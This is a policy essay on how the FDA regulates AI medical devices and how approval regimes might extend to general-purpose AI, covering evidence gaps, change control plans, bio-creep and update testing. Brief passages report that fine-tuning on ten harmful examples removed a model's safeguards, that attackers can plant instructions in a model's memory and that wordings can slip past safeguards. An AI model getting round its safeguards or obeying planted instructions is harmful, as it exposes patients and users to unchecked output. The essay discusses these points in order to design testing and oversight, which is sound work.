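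Well over 90% of authorised AI devices have gone through 510(k). That route works well when the predicate has good evidence behind it and the new device does the same job. But the predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and small differences add up along the chain. Muehlematter and colleagues reported in 2023 that more than a third of the AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 had a predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device in the chain to the next. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, had concluded in 2011 that 510(k) was not a reliable way to screen devices for safety and effectiveness.

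### The evidence behind cleared AI devices

IDx-DR had far better evidence than most AI devices. In 2021, Wu and colleagues examined public FDA summaries for 130 devices and found that companies had tested 126 of them only retrospectively, on data collected before the study. None of the 54 devices that Wu's team classed as high-risk had a prospective study, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the data. Testing how well software reads old scans can't show whether a busy doctor will overlook a tumour because the software missed it.

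Later studies found more prospective testing, but still not much. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reviewed 521 authorised AI devices in 2024. They found prospective validation for 148, including randomised trials for 22, and no published clinical validation for 226. Windecker and colleagues looked at 903 devices in 2025. The FDA's summaries described a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those studies, 41 were prospective and 12 were randomised. The two teams classified studies differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both found randomised trials for fewer than one device in 20.

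Some devices don't need a randomised trial. Software that sharpens a scan can be tested on image quality, and a trial that measured deaths would waste money. Gaps in the evidence are more worrying for software that tells a doctor which patient to treat first.

Recalls suggest that companies are missing problems they could have found before sale. Lee and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. Recalls were concentrated among devices with little or no reported clinical testing and those made by publicly traded companies. This doesn't prove that better trials would have prevented recalls, because large companies sell more devices and people find more faults in products they use often. Many recalls end with a software update. A device that nobody checks may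 never be recalled, so a low recall count is weak evidence of safety.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

Almost all of these devices do one job, whereas a generative system might answer questions about chest pain, calculate a dose and write a referral letter in the same conversation. Such systems have barely reached the regulated market. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on sale uses generative AI in a regulated way. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, describes a generative AI device called UpDoc that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in December 2025. The two sources may disagree because UpDoc, as Innolitics describes it, holds a conversation but follows a fixed medical protocol underneath.

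On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Formal policy may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and did not issue its main guidance until years later.

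The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, at four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm a wrong answer would cause if someone relied on it. Advice on using hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high-risk, even though both only give information. Similarly, a system that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than one that orders a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

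Companies could not lower a product's risk by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction. The FDA may also rate tools for patients as higher risk, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. According to Mondaq, it is considering the same for software that takes measurements, since even a doctor often can't check where the number came from. The FDA counts false alarms as well as missed illnesses, because a system that sends everyone with a headache to hospital also does harm.

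The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supported the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), calling them "a meaningful conceptual advance". But it asked the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a medical device. The Chamber's members include device makers and the developers of the underlying models, so it has an interest in keeping that definition narrow.

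Companies need to know where the boundary is. Covington notes that the FDA does not explain which generative tools count as devices, how much testing each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would settle part of this by specifying which AI health products the FDA oversees, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. For now, the FDA regulates products intended for medical use, so a patient can ask the same question of a general-purpose chatbot that has never been through device review.

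The first axis also has a weakness, since it is only reliable if supervisors pay attention. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to the usual method for assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. She reasons that errors are more likely to cause harm as software becomes more independent and people oversee it less. But a doctor who approves 200 AI-written prescriptions a day may catch few of the mistakes, so the supervised system could be nearly as dangerous as an autonomous one.

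### Why nobody can test every input

The FDA considers it "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" to a generative device. If a patient could plausibly reply in five ways at each of ten points in a conversation, there would be 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible conversations. Real patients can describe pain in far more than five ways. The system may also answer the same question differently each time, so a tester would have to run every conversation repeatedly.

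IDx could use a sample of 819 patients to represent the eye photographs it hadn't tested because all the photographs came from one type of camera and showed the same part of the body, and the trial's patients resembled the people the product would later screen. A company that makes an open-ended chatbot can't draw a representative sample of future conversations, because it doesn't know in advance what people will ask, and they will ask new things once they learn what the chatbot can do.

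A generative system's answers are also harder to grade. IDx-DR was either right or wrong about whether a patient had the disease. There may be several good replies to a frightened patient with a stomach ache, and an otherwise good reply could be dangerous if it left out one warning sign.

A company can avoid some of these problems by restricting what the language model does. If the model only collects information and a fixed protocol decides what to do, as Innolitics describes for UpDoc, testers can check the protocol in the ordinary way. They still have to test whether the model collects the information correctly, but that is a much smaller job than testing everything it might say.

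### Examining a device like a doctor

Medical schools also can't test a student on every patient she will meet, so they examine a sample of her knowledge, watch her work under supervision and reassess her later. The FDA is considering the same approach for generative devices, starting with benchmarking, a large set of standard tests that don't involve real patients.

Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover, though not every device would need all of them. Three concern safety, and would test how quickly the system recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, whether it expresses uncertainty, and whether people can trick or pressure it into going beyond its approved role. A system that refuses too many proper requests would also fail. Four elements cover clinical skill, including whether the system asks good follow-up questions and adjusts doses for weight and kidney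 function. Two cover reliability, for example whether it answers consistently when a question is reworded and works equally well for people with different accents. The last is for agents, which should stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

The people who mark the answers should be independent of both the device company and the model's developer. The FDA would apply this rule even when another AI system does the marking. But even an independent AI marker may make the same mistakes as the model it marks if both were trained on similar text. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) recommend using a marker from a different family of models and checking it against human experts. Most of the team works for Google, which develops such models.

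The second stage, clinical confirmation, would show whether the device works in practice. The FDA describes five methods, and companies would choose one that suits the device's risk.

| Method | What the company does | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Runs the device on information from past patients | How patients would have answered the device's own questions |
| Shadow deployment | Runs it during real care but hides its output from the people giving care | How doctors would react to its advice |
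| Standardised patients | Has trained actors describe an illness to it | How confused or frightened patients would describe theirs |
| Clinician adjudication | Asks clinicians to judge its work on real cases | Mistakes that the clinicians would also make |
| Prospective study | Tests it in a planned study, sometimes with random assignment | Harms too rare to appear in the study |

The comparison with doctors is useful because it leads companies to test several separate skills and then monitor the product in use. It misleads when people treat a pass as proof of general competence. A student who can calculate a difficult dose can almost certainly also tell that a man with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance. Examiners rely on such connections to infer general competence from a few hundred questions, but nobody has shown that they hold for language models.

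There is some evidence that language models rely partly on familiar patterns when they answer medical exam questions. In 2025, Bedi and colleagues took 68 such questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the answer should have chosen the new option, but the accuracy of six models fell by between 9 and 38 percentage points. Some may have seen the original questions in training. The sample was small, and newer models may do better. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues regard exam-style benchmarks as a necessary starting point that cannot establish how a system will perform in real use.

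Good answers from a model also do not guarantee good decisions by the person using it. Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models date from 2024, but a more knowledgeable model will not help a patient who forgets to mention an important symptom. Trained actors would probably mention it, so the FDA should want tests with untrained people for a product that patients use alone.

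Doctors also make different mistakes from one another. Suppose a thousand doctors and one device each miss 2 percent of heart attacks. If a doctor misses one, a colleague may well catch it. The device may miss the same unusual kind of heart attack in every hospital that uses it, and a second opinion from the same device will not help.

In other ways, a device is easier to examine than a person. Testers can give it 10,000 cases overnight, repeat a question 50 times and run the whole examination again after an update. They can also examine the exact product patients will use, whereas a doctor may be tired or distracted when she sees patients.

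The FDA still has to decide what counts as a pass. It suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The choice of benchmark could determine whether a device passes. The report on the IDx-DR trial cites earlier studies in which eye specialists caught between about a third and three-quarters of cases by examining patients directly. A system could catch more cases than those specialists and still miss IDx's target of 85 percent.

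Lenz thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for testing that device companies already do. She objects that the FDA doesn't explain how companies should define what a generative device is supposed to do, which they must settle before they can set a passing score. The ten elements also shouldn't be combined into a single score, because a device that communicates warmly but fails to recognise a stroke could then pass on its average.

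### When another company controls the model

Many device companies will build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model made by another developer. The FDA wants them to test the finished device, because instructions, filters and connected databases can change how the model behaves. But the device company may know little about the model itself. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the model can determine behaviour that matters for safety, such as when the device refuses a request, while the model's developer keeps the details secret.

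The FDA's suggested solution is a master file. The developer would send the agency confidential information about the training data, known failures in healthcare and how it notifies customers of updates. Device companies could refer to the file in their applications without reading it. Drug regulation has a similar arrangement, which lets an ingredient supplier show its recipe to the FDA without revealing it to the drug company. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device company would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

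The files would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A large developer may earn only a small part of its revenue from medical devices and could decide that the business is not worth the trouble. If the FDA required stronger evidence for devices built on models without a file, device companies would have a reason to choose suppliers that cooperate, which would give them more influence over developers.

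The developer can also change the model without asking the device company, so a device that passed its tests could later behave differently. The company could negotiate a contract that keeps the old version available and run the same test questions every night to look for changes. A predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes that the FDA has authorised in advance, might cover some updates.

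### Less proof before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA has asked how manufacturers, hospitals and others should divide this work.

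Innolitics strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of people and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper applications, but it is right that a study cannot cover later versions. Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will agree. The agency has offered device makers a similar trade before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through.

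The FDA's experience with drugs is a reason for caution, since companies have often left the studies they promised at approval unfinished for years. Monitoring can also be slow to reveal rare errors. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 2,000, and clinicians review 500 randomly chosen conversations a month. They would have a 78 percent chance of seeing no dangerous advice in the first month, and would need about a year to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If patients had 100,000 conversations a month, the device would by then have given dangerous advice about 600 times.

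Clinicians could find such errors sooner if a program flagged conversations that mentioned chest pain, suicide or high doses. They would still need to review some conversations at random, because the program would find only the dangers its designers had thought of.

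## Influenza vaccines and adaptive devices: approving changes in advance

Flu vaccines change almost every year because the virus mutates, and a vaccine that worked last winter may do little against this winter's strains. Regulators do not ask for a new efficacy trial each time. Every February, the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next northern winter. The FDA then chooses strains for the United States, usually after consulting an advisory committee, and each manufacturer files a supplement to its existing licence. Manufacturers need about six months to make the doses, and a trial that counted flu cases could finish only after the winter in which people needed the vaccine.

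The FDA can do without the trial because manufacturers change so little. Most of them grow the new virus in chicken eggs, then inactivate and purify it as they did the old one. A standard dose still contains 15 micrograms of haemagglutinin per strain, and a routine laboratory test measures the amount of this surface protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. European regulators also used to require an annual antibody study in about a hundred people, but they dropped it in the mid-2010s because they learned little from it.

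The laboratory test shows that a manufacturer has made the vaccine properly, but not that the vaccine will match the viruses people catch. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that vaccination cut the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by 60 percent in the winter of 2010 but by only 19 percent in 2014, when the main strain had mutated after the vaccine strains were chosen. Regulators tolerate bad years because a poorly matched vaccine is usually ineffective rather than dangerous.

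There has been at least one serious exception. In 2008, the European Union approved Pandemrix, a vaccine containing a bird flu strain. Its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, wanted a tested recipe ready so that it could insert whatever strain caused the next pandemic. When swine flu spread in 2009, the company switched to that strain, and more than 30 million Europeans received the vaccine. The next year, doctors in Finland and Sweden noticed that vaccinated children were developing narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. Finnish researchers estimated one extra case for about every 16,000 vaccinated people aged 4 to 19. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk that small would have taken a trial of 48,000 young people with no cases.

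### Changing how a drug is made

Companies also change how they make ordinary drugs, for example when they buy new equipment or switch suppliers. The FDA sorts these changes by how likely they are to affect the quality of the drug.

| Size of change | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A different mix of inactive ingredients | Wait for the FDA's approval |
| Moderate | A new container that should not affect the drug | Notify the FDA, usually 30 days before selling the changed product |
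| Minor | Removing a colouring | Describe it in the next annual report |

The company also has to show that the changed product matches the old one. This is easy for a simple chemical such as lithium carbonate, but with large proteins made in living cells, a laboratory may miss a difference that matters to the immune system. In 1998, Johnson & Johnson replaced a stabilising ingredient in Eprex, an anaemia drug it sold outside the United States. Over the next six years, doctors reported about 175 patients whose immune systems attacked both the drug and the body's natural version of it. As a result, the patients stopped making red blood cells.

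If a company expects to make a change later, it can send the FDA a comparability protocol, which sets out how it will test the new product against the old. Once the FDA approves the protocol, the company can often make the change with less notice. The FDA (2021) has published examples of how companies can identify "established conditions", the parts of a manufacturing process that they may not change without telling the regulator.

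These arrangements work because manufacturers know the process well, change little at a time and can test whether the new product is equivalent to the old. AI developers also know exactly how they trained a model, and they can retrain it on slightly newer data. But a small change in training can alter the model's behaviour in ways nobody thought to test for, and developers have no test comparable to measuring haemagglutinin in a vaccine.

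### The update problem

The FDA's system for medical devices is designed for devices that stay largely the same after review. A company that wants to change its device generally has to file again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Refiling is tolerable for a pacemaker, but less so for software, which can improve every month.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, called this the "update problem". If a regulator authorises only the version it reviewed, as the FDA did with IDx-DR's locked algorithm, patients lose the improvements the software could have made by learning from new cases. But patients will soon be using a version nobody has tested if the regulator lets the software keep learning.

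Babic and colleagues also argue that locking an algorithm gives less protection than it seems to, because its performance can change even if its code does not. One reason is concept drift, a change in the relationship between what the software measures and what it predicts. A program trained before 2020 to diagnose patients with a cough and a fever would have been wrong much more often once covid arrived. Another is covariate shift, a change in the mix of patients, as when a hospital starts using software trained on adults to assess children. Algorithms can also be unstable, giving different answers for two nearly identical patients.

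For these reasons, Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes. They are right that even a locked algorithm needs monitoring. But monitoring finds rare errors only after patients have been exposed to them, so it is a poor substitute for testing an update before release.

### A change control plan in practice

The FDA decided to rely heavily on predetermined change control plans, which it first proposed in 2019. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve them. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

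According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the company expects to make. The modification protocol explains how the company will develop, test and introduce them, including the results a new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without applying again.

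A plan does not give a company blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says plans are unsuitable for safety fixes, new patient populations and most changes that would need new clinical data.

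Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, a small California company, shows how a plan works. The software reads CT scans of the lungs and reports whether they suggest idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease that doctors find hard to tell apart from some 200 others. Doctors consider its answer along with other evidence before resorting to an invasive test such as a biopsy.

In November 2025, the FDA cleared a plan for changes to Fibresolve. Imvaria may change the network's design, add training data, and give the software extra information such as the patient's age, sex and lung function, as long as the software still uses the scan. Imvaria must test each new version by the same statistical standards as the original and show that the new version is at least "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin. The impact assessment for a new network design lists better performance as the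 benefit, and the risks as worse performance or software that works in fewer kinds of hospital. If Imvaria departs from the plan in a way that changes the intended use or could significantly affect safety, it must file a new application, and selling the device without one would be illegal.

Imvaria has since built a second version, which combines the original network with a newer one that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. If any of that information is missing, the software uses version 1. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author.

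| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, because the plan allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points on either measure. It is less clear whether version 2 is better than version 1. They disagreed about only ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two, which could easily be luck.

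Ten points is a generous margin for a test that catches only 41 percent of cases. Imvaria also had to show a sensitivity above 30 percent and a specificity above 80 percent, but in a large enough study, a version that caught 32 percent of cases could have met both requirements. Using the same 300 people makes the comparison fairer, because neither version gets an easier group. But if Imvaria tries out versions 3 to 10 on them too, it will gradually learn which designs suit those particular patients, and each pass will be weaker evidence that the test works on others.

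Few AI devices have a change control plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that a team led by Patryk Dabek found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. The team called this a "missed opportunity" but could not identify the barriers. One barrier may be that a company has to predict what it will want to change, which is difficult in a fast-moving field.

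Outsiders can also have trouble finding out what a company has permission to change. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* recommends that public documents describe the planned changes, the tests and how the company will inform users. Dabek's team found a list of modifications for 90 percent of the plans, but an impact assessment for only 72 percent.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

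### How small losses add up

A test that works well for one update may be inadequate for twenty. Suppose a regulator's test passes 5 percent of harmful updates. If a company submits 20 harmful updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, assuming the results are independent, for example because the company uses new patients each time. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the regulator would have to cut the error rate of each test to about 0.26 percent. The company would then need roughly twice as many test cases to keep the same chance of getting a good update approved.

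Some AI companies release far more than 20 updates. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) mentions that Cursor, which makes tools for programmers, updates one of its models several times a day. Three updates a day would be about 1,100 a year. If only one in 50 were harmful, a test that missed 5 percent of harmful updates would still have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least one within the year.

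Performance can fall even if every test result is correct. Suppose a regulator accepts any update that is no more than 5 points worse than the current version, and each update is 2 points worse. All of them pass, and after ten updates the product is 20 points worse. Statisticians call this bio-creep. They first worried about it with drugs, where a company may have to show only that its product is not much worse than an existing one, which may have been approved the same way.

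Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for a diagnostic test. In most of the policies they compared, an update could lower sensitivity or specificity by up to 5 points if it improved the other. Their imaginary company exploited this with pairs of updates. The first lowered sensitivity by 2.5 points and raised specificity by 1.25, and the second did the reverse. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but every pair left both measures 1.25 points lower.

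They also simulated a company whose updates improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and better, and one that kept retraining its software on more data. The table gives the product's sensitivity under each policy, with the final values in the first two columns of results and the average over the simulation in the last.

| Policy | Updates slowly get worse (final) | Updates improve, then alternate (final) | Retraining on more data (average) |
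|---|---|---|---|
| Allow no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Allow every update | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed bio-creep, and sensitivity fell by more than 7 points over about nine updates. Comparing with the original version prevented that, but a product that had improved could lose most of its improvement in a later update and still pass, because it was no worse than the original.

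The last policy avoids both problems by requiring each update to pass a comparison with every version approved so far. It also gives the company an error budget, which in the simulations limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds of testing. Each test uses part of the budget, and the company gets that part back once the test is old enough. If the company spreads the budget evenly, each test has an error rate of a little over 1 percent, rather than 5 percent.

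When the updates are good, this protection makes patients wait longer for them. The retraining company's software averaged 92.2 percent sensitivity if the regulator allowed every update and 82.5 percent under the strictest policy, because improvements took longer to prove. It eventually reached about 95 percent under both policies.

All these results assume that the patients stay the same. When Feng and colleagues let conditions change so that the best version also kept changing, the strict policy did slightly worse than allowing no updates, with an average sensitivity of 69 percent compared with 71 percent. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that can cope with such shifts. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates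 in between.

According to the summary of Fibresolve's plan, Imvaria must compare a new network design with the prior version, so bio-creep could in principle occur. The fixed minimums of 30 and 80 percent limit how far it could go. Flu vaccines have a much tighter safeguard of this kind, because manufacturers measure each year's vaccine against the same 15 micrograms, not last year's batch.

### Certifying the company instead

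Checking every update takes a lot of work, so the FDA also explored certifying the companies that make the software. In 2017 it began a pilot called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. The FDA planned to assess how well each company designed its software, protected patients and handled security. A company that did well could sell low-risk software without review and get a faster review for riskier products. In return, it would share data on how its products performed in use.

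The law requires the FDA to judge devices, and in 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren and two colleagues questioned whether the agency had the authority for Pre-Cert. The FDA could not excuse the nine companies from normal review, so it tested its appraisals alongside ordinary applications, and the pilot included only a few products. The agency ended the pilot in September 2022 without precertifying any company, concluding that a real programme would need a new law.

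The pilot therefore never tested its main assumption, that a good company can be relied on to make safe products. The history of drugs gives reason to doubt it. *Fortune* magazine named Merck the most admired company in America every year from 1987 to 1993, and Merck later sold Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. Companies can also change as quickly as their software. Pear Therapeutics, one of the nine companies in the pilot, filed for bankruptcy seven months after the pilot ended.

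Evaluating the company makes more sense as a condition for using a change control plan. The FDA lets Imvaria test its own updates and decide whether they pass, so it needs to know that Imvaria does this honestly. Device makers already have to review, approve and document every design change, including changes they don't submit to the FDA, and inspectors can check those records.

### How a general-purpose model changes after release

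The tests in Fibresolve's plan only have to detect whether the software has become worse, but a general-purpose AI model can become more dangerous by getting better. A new version that is much better at finding faults in computer code, for example, is more useful to criminals as well as programmers. A plan for such a model would need upper as well as lower limits on performance, so that a developer has to stop and apply again if a new version does much better at dangerous tasks than the version the regulator reviewed.

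The most obvious change is new weights. A plan could cover light retraining, for example to add recent news or make the model's answers less long-winded, because the developer is repeating a known process with slightly different data, much as a vaccine maker does with a new strain. The developer would have to compare the retrained model with every approved version, including how often its safeguards fail. A model from a new, larger training run should get a full review, even if the developer sells it under the same name, because it is more like a new vaccine. Any version that exceeds the upper limits should also get a full review, however little retraining it had.

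Other companies also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This can damage its safeguards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, after which it complied with nearly any harmful request. They found that ordinary, harmless examples could also weaken the safeguards, though less severely.

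If fine-tuning takes place on the developer's computers, a plan could require the developer to screen the examples and repeat its safety tests before the customer can use the fine-tuned model. A new review should follow if the model fails a test or the customer wants to use it for something the regulator has not considered. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, no plan can control what other people do with them. Before publication, a regulator would have to test how easily people can remove the safeguards, and assume that someone will remove them.

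Wilf-Townsend gives an example of how hard it can be to assign responsibility for such changes. A developer trains its model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the problem but probably understands the model least of the three. A plan could at least specify in advance who must test for discrimination and how often.

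New tools can make a model more dangerous without any change to its weights. A plan could cover tools that only read information, such as a search engine, and tools whose actions people can easily undo. The regulator should review the model again before it can spend money, run programs on other people's computers or do anything else irreversible.

Memory is harder to test because its effects build up. A developer usually tests a model with an empty memory, but after six months of conversations the same model may behave differently, and an attacker may have planted false instructions in its memory. A plan could allow memory up to a certain size if the developer also tests the model with full memories, including some that contain planted instructions. The plan should require a new review before the developer removes the size limit or lets one user's memories affect answers to other users.

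Learning during use would go further, because the model would update its own weights as people worked with it. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could do this in the way a human brain does. If a lab releases one, every user could end up with a different model. He points out that laws that regulate models based on the computing power used in training would then miss abilities a model gained later.

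Suppose a million people each have their own copy, and the developer tests 300 of them at random without finding a dangerous one. By the rule of three, up to 1 percent of the copies, or 10,000, could still be dangerous. Checking every copy would be more reliable, but Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individuals could raise privacy concerns. A plan might still work if the developer limited how far a copy could change, ran the same test questions on every copy each night, and restored the last safe version of any copy that failed. The regulator should review the whole system again if many copies failed in the same way, or if the developer wanted to merge what the copies had learned into the model that everyone uses.

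Finally, the world can change while the model stays the same. Teenagers may start using a writing assistant as a therapist, a hospital may connect it to patient records, or criminals may discover a wording that gets past its safeguards. A developer cannot list such events in advance, so a change control plan is little help. The approval could expire after a fixed period, and the regulator could reopen it early if a new use grew beyond an agreed share of requests or if reports of a particular harm increased.

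Vaccine makers face the same problem, since the flu virus changes even if the vaccine doesn't. They learn about the changes from laboratories in more than 120 countries, which collect samples from patients all year and share their findings through the World Health Organization. AI developers and regulators have no comparable network for tracking changes in how people use a model. Without one, they would often learn about a dangerous new use only after it had hurt someone.

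## Proposals for an FDA for AI, 2016 to 2024

The FDA reviews an AI system only if its maker intends it for medical use. Since 2016, lawyers, researchers and some AI executives have proposed giving a regulator similar power over AI in general. They disagree about what the regulator should approve and when.

### Four designs

Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, first circulated his article "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2016. In a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, he compares complex drugs to "black-box algorithms". The FDA gained most of its powers after disasters, and Tutt hoped that an AI agency could avoid repeating that history. He wanted companies to get approval before selling the most complex and dangerous algorithms. They would have to show that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had taken steps to prevent harmful misuse.

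The idea reached Congress after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) set out a more detailed design. The institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 20 experts and concluded that foundation models are at least as complex and novel as the medical devices the FDA classes as highest-risk, and potentially as dangerous.

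It proposed two approvals. A developer would need the first just before releasing a model widely, and would have to submit its own test results, outside auditors' reports and findings from small trial releases. Anyone who wanted to use the model in a high-risk setting would then need the second from that industry's regulator. An electricity company, for example, would apply to the energy regulator, which could rely on the first review and concentrate on how the company planned to use the model.

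The AI Now Institute brought together experts on drugs and AI in 2023 and asked whether AI needed its own FDA. Many concluded, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute's 2024 report takes no position on creating an agency but argues that FDA-style approval suits specific applications best. A regulator can test whether a hiring tool picks good employees, but not everything people might do with a general-purpose model. For those models, the institute wants developers at least to document how they built them, including the training data. It also suggests borrowing from financial regulators, who look for risks that could spread through a whole system.

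Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer that planned to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training. It would have to submit details of the model, a timetable, predictions of how the model's abilities would grow, and proof of its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy it and which safety measures the developer had to maintain.

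| Design | What needs approval | When | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt | The most complex and dangerous algorithms | Before sale | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use, and steps against misuse |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Foundation models, and their high-risk uses | Before wide release, and again before high-risk use | Outside audits, the developer's own tests and small trial releases |
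| AI Now Institute | Specific applications | Before sale | Benefits and harms in that application |
| *Certified Safe* | Models above a threshold of computing power | Before training, and again before release | Predictions and security plans, then experiments for each requirement |

The best stage for a review depends on the harm. A hiring tool may discriminate because of the records an employer feeds into it, so a regulator has to test it in that setting. But a model that can write convincing fraudulent emails has that ability before anyone builds a product with it. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the companies that build applications would address such risks too late, because the model may already have spread.

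### What approval regulation depends on

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell identified conditions that make the FDA's system possible. The regulator must know what product it is judging and which firm is responsible for it. It needs tests that measure the product's risks. It must also be able to see when a firm is developing and testing a product, and to stop people from selling unapproved products. They doubted that frontier AI met these conditions, but thought it might later.

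A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can usually say what it has approved. AI models change so easily that a regulator would have to decide which versions count as new products and which are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to another.

Governments have tried to define the product by the computing power used to train it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The AI Now Institute pointed out that this was just above the amount used for the largest model then in use, so the rule covered no model on the market. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The computing power used in training has also become a less reliable measure of a model's ability. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they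 answer, which doesn't count as training.

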